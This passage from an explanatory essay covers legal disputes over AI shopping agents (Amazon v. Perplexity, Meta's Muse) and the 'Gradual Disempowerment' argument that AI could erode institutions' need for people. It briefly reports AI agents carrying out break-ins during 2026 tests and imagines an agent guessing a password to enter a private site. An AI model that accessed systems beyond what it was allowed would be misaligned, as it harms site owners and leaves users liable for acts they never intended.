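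The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because it had mostly concerned authorisation and had not analysed who gained access. They also worried that, under Amazon's theory, Perplexity's customers would be helping it break in and could be guilty of a crime for using a browser. Courts are supposed to read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused, and they doubted that Congress had meant to punish those customers.

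Amazon had also argued that its reputation suffered because the Assistant made shopping worse. The judges found this harm rather abstract. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they reasoned that customers would blame the Assistant for a poor experience because they had chosen to use it. So customers could be the ones visiting the store and still regard the Assistant as a separate product.

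Making so much depend on the design has odd results. If a second version of Comet ran entirely on Perplexity's servers and contacted Amazon from there, the customer would type the same request and get the same kettle, but Ropes & Gray warn that this version might count as access by Perplexity. The distinction is defensible in a law about breaking into computers, because applying that law requires identifying who went in. It's a poor test of whether an agent acts as an extension of its user, because the user may not know which version they have.

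In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the Amazon case with earlier disputes over who performs an act online. In one, the court held that customers of a remote video recording service made the copies themselves because they pressed the button. In another, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. Goldman thinks the Amazon ruling invites courts to examine how much a provider helps its customers, and to treat the provider as the one acting once that help passes some undefined point.

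The ruling would be harder to apply to an agent that makes more of its own choices. A customer who sends the Assistant to Amazon clearly means to visit Amazon. But suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest kettle anywhere, and it gets into a private wholesale site by guessing a password. The customer didn't intend that, and perhaps nobody at the company did either. The software can't be guilty, because it isn't a person. A law that punishes only intentional access might then not apply to anyone. Such a case is plausible, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out break-ins during tests in 2026.

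Amazon raised a similar concern when it asked the court to reconsider, warning of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" that it said website owners were best placed to prevent (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the August ruling concerned only whether to stop Perplexity before a final decision.

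On 21 September Amazon filed a revised complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The judges' August reasoning depended on what the servers did, so it might not hold if Amazon can prove that they did more than the judges believed.

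The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon told customers who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

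The comparison treats the agent as a separate business, but Amazon's contract argument doesn't depend on that. If the customer has agreed not to use AI agents in the store, using one breaks the agreement whether the agent is an outsider or the customer's equipment. The Ninth Circuit left this argument open when it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

Goldman points out that if customers are the ones visiting the website, Amazon might sue them instead. He sees a difficult trade-off, because websites need to keep out hostile visitors, but people can't be expected to check for permission every time they open a page.

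### An outsider and an instrument at the same time

Suppose Heppner had asked Comet to buy him a book on securities fraud from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning implies that he would have visited Amazon himself, using the Assistant as his instrument. He would probably also have told an outsider what he was reading, under Rakoff's reasoning, because the screenshots went to Perplexity.

These conclusions are compatible because they depend on different facts. Whether a visit to a store counts as Heppner's depends on who made it, but the privacy of his reading depends on who received the information. Similarly, the driver of a rented van makes the journey even if a tracking device reports the van's location to the rental company.

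Lawyers can use the word "tool" to support opposite results. Patti reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, so using it doesn't expose a litigant's thoughts to anyone who matters. Rakoff thought the argument that Claude is like any other software weakened Heppner's claim, since software can't have the human relationship that a privilege protects. Both judges were right that the chatbot wasn't a person, but that fact alone didn't determine whether its user deserved protection.

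Consistent rules can still be hard on the user. Someone in Heppner's position may lose confidentiality for what he tells a chatbot, as if he had told a stranger, and still be responsible for an AI agent's website visits as if he had made them himself. Lawmakers could change the first rule without changing the second, for example by protecting what people tell a chatbot while preparing a legal defence.

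The second rule is also not fully settled, because the Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of case. If the Assistant ordered thirty kettles instead of one, the customer would count as the one who visited Amazon under the hacking law, but could still argue that Perplexity should pay for the extra twenty-nine.

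## How institutions could stop needing people

When the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping agent a tool, it treated the customer as the one visiting the store. Society could come to need people much less even if every AI system remained a tool in this sense and did only what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small, ordinary improvements in AI could bring this about without any system escaping human control.

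"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers need readers. A government that lets its workforce fall ill collects less tax, so it has a reason to protect people's health even if it doesn't care about them. If AI does the work instead, that incentive weakens, and so may deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. Companies and governments could then lose their reason to help people, possibly with humans in charge throughout, whereas in Lo and Zhao's population model the AI systems lose it as they need people less for repairs.

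### An economy with fewer workers

People influence an economy mainly by working and by spending what they earn. A company replaces workers when AI does the job more cheaply, and may lose business to rivals if it doesn't. As wages shrink, wage earners spend less, and companies turn to customers who still have money. For example, a builder with one plot of land could put up flats or a data centre. Tenants with good wages can outbid the data centre's owner, but if they lose their jobs, the builder can earn more from the data centre and choose it without any hostility towards tenants.

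Clark expects many of the remaining customers to be businesses that rely heavily on AI. In his essay forecasting automated AI research, he predicts a new generation of companies that own many computers, or spend heavily on AI services, and employ few people. They would form a "machine economy" inside the human one and trade increasingly with one another. Eventually, AI systems might run some of them. Clark doesn't say when this would happen or how large it would be. He infers it from tests of AI on programming and research, which are indirect evidence about whether AI could run a business.

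Trade between machines can still serve people. Steelworks rarely sell to households, but households buy cars and washing machines made with their steel. Similarly, if an AI-run mine supplies an AI-run chip factory, the chain serves patients when the chips go into hospital scanners, but it may not serve anyone when they go into a data centre used to design better mines.

A machine economy that reinvested most of its output could grow very fast. If it started at 1% of all output and grew by 30% a year while the human economy grew by 2%, the two would be the same size after about 19 years. The human economy would be about 46% larger than at the start, so people needn't be poorer, but they would direct only half of the whole economy. They would become poorer if the machine economy outbid them for land and energy, whose supply can't grow by 30% a year for long.

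Workers' share of income in American business fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Corporate profits rose by 9% in the same quarter (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). But AI can't explain most of the decline. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby, and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Even at 57%, the share had already lost about 7 of the 11 points it has fallen since 2000. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco thinks that even the recent gains in American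 productivity predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

The labour share is also an imperfect measure of human influence, because most of the money that doesn't go to workers goes to owners, who are people too. Kulveit and colleagues want economists to track AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, which would be more informative.

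Spending by AI agents is still closely tied to people. A customer who uses Perplexity's Assistant or Meta's Muse to shop on Amazon says what to look for and pays the bill. Similarly, agents at OpenAI now work more hours than people, but staff still set the priorities.

### When a state no longer lives on wages

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can order. AI could replace people in all these roles, but the effect on taxes is the easiest to analyze.

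Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, at first mostly from wages and later mostly from AI firms. It can spend 4 units either on schools, which raise wages and the revenue from them by 10%, or on power lines, which do the same for AI profits.

| | Mostly from wages | Mostly from AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 70 | 20 |
| Revenue from AI firms | 10 | 60 |
| Other revenue | 20 | 20 |
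| Net return on the schools | +3 | −2 |
| Net return on the power lines | −3 | +2 |
| Loss if half the workforce strikes for a year | 35 | 10 |
| Loss if half the AI firms leave | 5 | 30 |

Total revenue is the same in both columns, so the state can still afford the schools. It has lost only its financial reason to build them, which disappears once wages bring in less than 40. Bargaining power has also moved from workers to AI firms, because a strike would now cost the treasury much less than the firms' departure.

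*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a more extreme version of this shift. A few AI companies might supply so much of the world's mental work that they could withhold it from a country, as workers do in a national strike. Elites that no longer needed an educated workforce would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and is less concerned about AI escaping its owners than about what the owners would do.

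### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil sales. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent for governments funded by AI. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the units of text that AI models process), goes further and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

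A government can live on oil and still look after its people, as Oman's has. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, report that child deaths there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, even though the two countries had similar resource income per person and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to fear of an organised movement that was trying to overthrow the government. The government used welfare to win over the movement's potential supporters. In oil-rich states that faced such a threat, secondary-school enrolment over the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in those that didn't. Separatist movements had no such effect, because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country.

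This means rulers who don't need people's taxes may still provide for them if they fear a revolt. But a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones might have much less to fear, and the outcome would then be more like Equatorial Guinea's.

Oil's effect on democracy is clearest in countries that weren't already democratic. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Studies disagreed about whether oil weakened existing democracies. Oil may hinder democracy partly because governments with oil income rely less on taxes. In a field experiment in Indonesia that Ross describes, taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, but a windfall didn't. However, the statistical support for this explanation across countries is somewhat fragile.

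Established democracies seem to cope well with oil wealth. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries peaked, with a weighted mix of countries that had been similar beforehand but had no such peak. On average, democracy scores were 8% lower than in the comparison mixes, but India and Colombia, which were already strongly democratic, showed no significant change. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* adds that Norway, Canada and Denmark have remained stable democracies, and that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

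Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) followed individual countries over time and found that relying on oil or minerals didn't undermine democracy. Michael Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments seized their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep the profits.

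If Andersen and Ross are right, AI would make a government independent of its citizens only if the government could capture the profits from AI. Most governments might be unable to, because an AI company, unlike an oil field, can serve a country from abroad and book its profits elsewhere. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulated this case and found that corporate tax raised almost nothing, while a levy on digital services raised money wherever the servers were. A state that lost its wage taxes and failed to replace them would be poor and would depend even more on its remaining taxpayers.

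The comparison with oil can also understate the danger. Norwegians kept their jobs when the oil money arrived, and even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, clerks and doctors. If AI supplied both the revenue and the staff, a state would no longer depend on people to do this work.

### Culture and human attention

Stories, customs and beliefs spread when people repeat them. People tend to drop ideas that ruin those who hold them, which gives some protection against harmful ideas. Kulveit and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI writes more of the material, chooses what each person sees and takes part in conversations. Ideas could then spread because they suit the AI systems that pass them on, even if they harm people.

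The change may begin with people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. An editor might use AI to publish ten times as many articles as a rival, keep whatever style attracts the most clicks, and drive the rival out of business. Although a person approved every article, the publication may then express values that neither its staff nor its readers would have chosen.

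The argument is weaker for culture than for work, because a song or a news story needs an audience, and so far the audience is human. Culture might therefore go on needing people for longer than factories do. But it might still serve them badly, because needing people's attention is a reason to hold it whether or not that does them good. A gambling app, for example, depends completely on its users and can harm them.

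### How the three changes reinforce one another

People usually rely on one system to correct another. If the economy treats them badly, they can vote for different laws, and if the government treats them badly, newspapers and campaigns can expose it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these checks at the same time. Workers who lose their wages have less money for unions and newspapers, while AI firms have more to spend on lobbying. The firms win looser rules, which speed up automation. AI-written media may then make the result seem normal.

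The spiral isn't inevitable, because the same job losses could anger voters and lead to stricter laws. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Building AI is expensive, and companies might struggle to pay for it if their customers were losing their incomes. The spiral could then stall, at least until the machine economy could finance itself.

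### Ownership and votes

On LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate, one critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their money. Even if AI ran every company, the profits would still belong to the owners, who could spend them on art or anything else. Politicians could also win elections by promising to end a system that starved voters. The critic thought AI was more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to take it from everyone.

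This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. In the critic's scenario, AI might not need human workers, but it would still get its purposes from people, and people would still decide which systems to keep. That would not protect people who live on wages and own no shares. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund, as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into broadly shared assets.

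Ownership also depends on law. One of the paper's authors agreed with much of the criticism, but expected the critic's assumption about AI rights to fail first. If AI systems could own property, their profits wouldn't have to go to any person. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting such ownership, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

Unlike wages, votes don't depend on a person being useful. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but whose votes count as much as anyone's. This spending is the best everyday evidence that states also look after people who don't produce anything. But pensioners worked earlier in life, and many have working relatives, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. The oil research suggests that timing matters, since the countries that coped best were strongly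 democratic beforehand. This is a reason to pass tax and ownership rules while governments still depend on voters' work.

### Whether helpful AI would protect its users

Another reply is that AI that truly served people would warn them. People could ask it what was going to happen, learn that they were about to lose all their influence, and ask how to prevent it. If they drifted into disaster anyway, their AI systems would presumably have failed to serve them.

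A commenter in the same discussion doubted this, because people want things that conflict. Someone may want a good future but not want to question a cherished belief or upset their neighbours. An AI that respects those wishes can serve its user faithfully while the user ends up worse off. Another commenter answered that those who did listen would keep their influence, so the loss would be limited. But if only one person in a hundred listened, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold.

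People could all follow good advice and still end up worse off. Imagine 100 companies whose workers are also one another's customers. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves 10 units, but the lost wages reduce sales by 15 units, spread evenly across all 100 companies. An honest AI adviser would tell each owner that replacing staff pays, because the company saves 10 units and bears only 0.15 of the lost sales. If all 100 companies do it, each saves 10 units but loses 15 in sales.

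The advisers could point this out and help negotiate an agreement, but somebody would have to enforce it. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says that even perfectly loyal personal AI representatives wouldn't necessarily solve such problems in people's favour, and a critic disagrees. The critic is probably right where a working government can make agreements binding, but the author is probably right where governments compete with one another as the companies do.

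Loyal AI also has to be loyal to someone, and calling it a tool doesn't specify whom. Much of the most powerful AI will probably work for companies and government agencies. An AI that served a company perfectly would help the company cut its wage bill.

### Competition for customers

Companies that ignore what buyers want lose sales, however few people they employ. Competition between AI suppliers would also lower prices, giving customers more of the benefit. Carvalho therefore treats competition policy as a critical remedy. If one company supplied most of the world's mental work, its customers would have no other supplier to switch to.

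This reply works as long as people have money to spend. Companies compete for spending, and a person with no income has nothing to spend. In the example of the builder, fierce competition would only have made the data centre go up faster. If people did a tenth of an economy's spending and AI-run businesses did the rest, a company could fail every human customer and still keep nine-tenths of its market.
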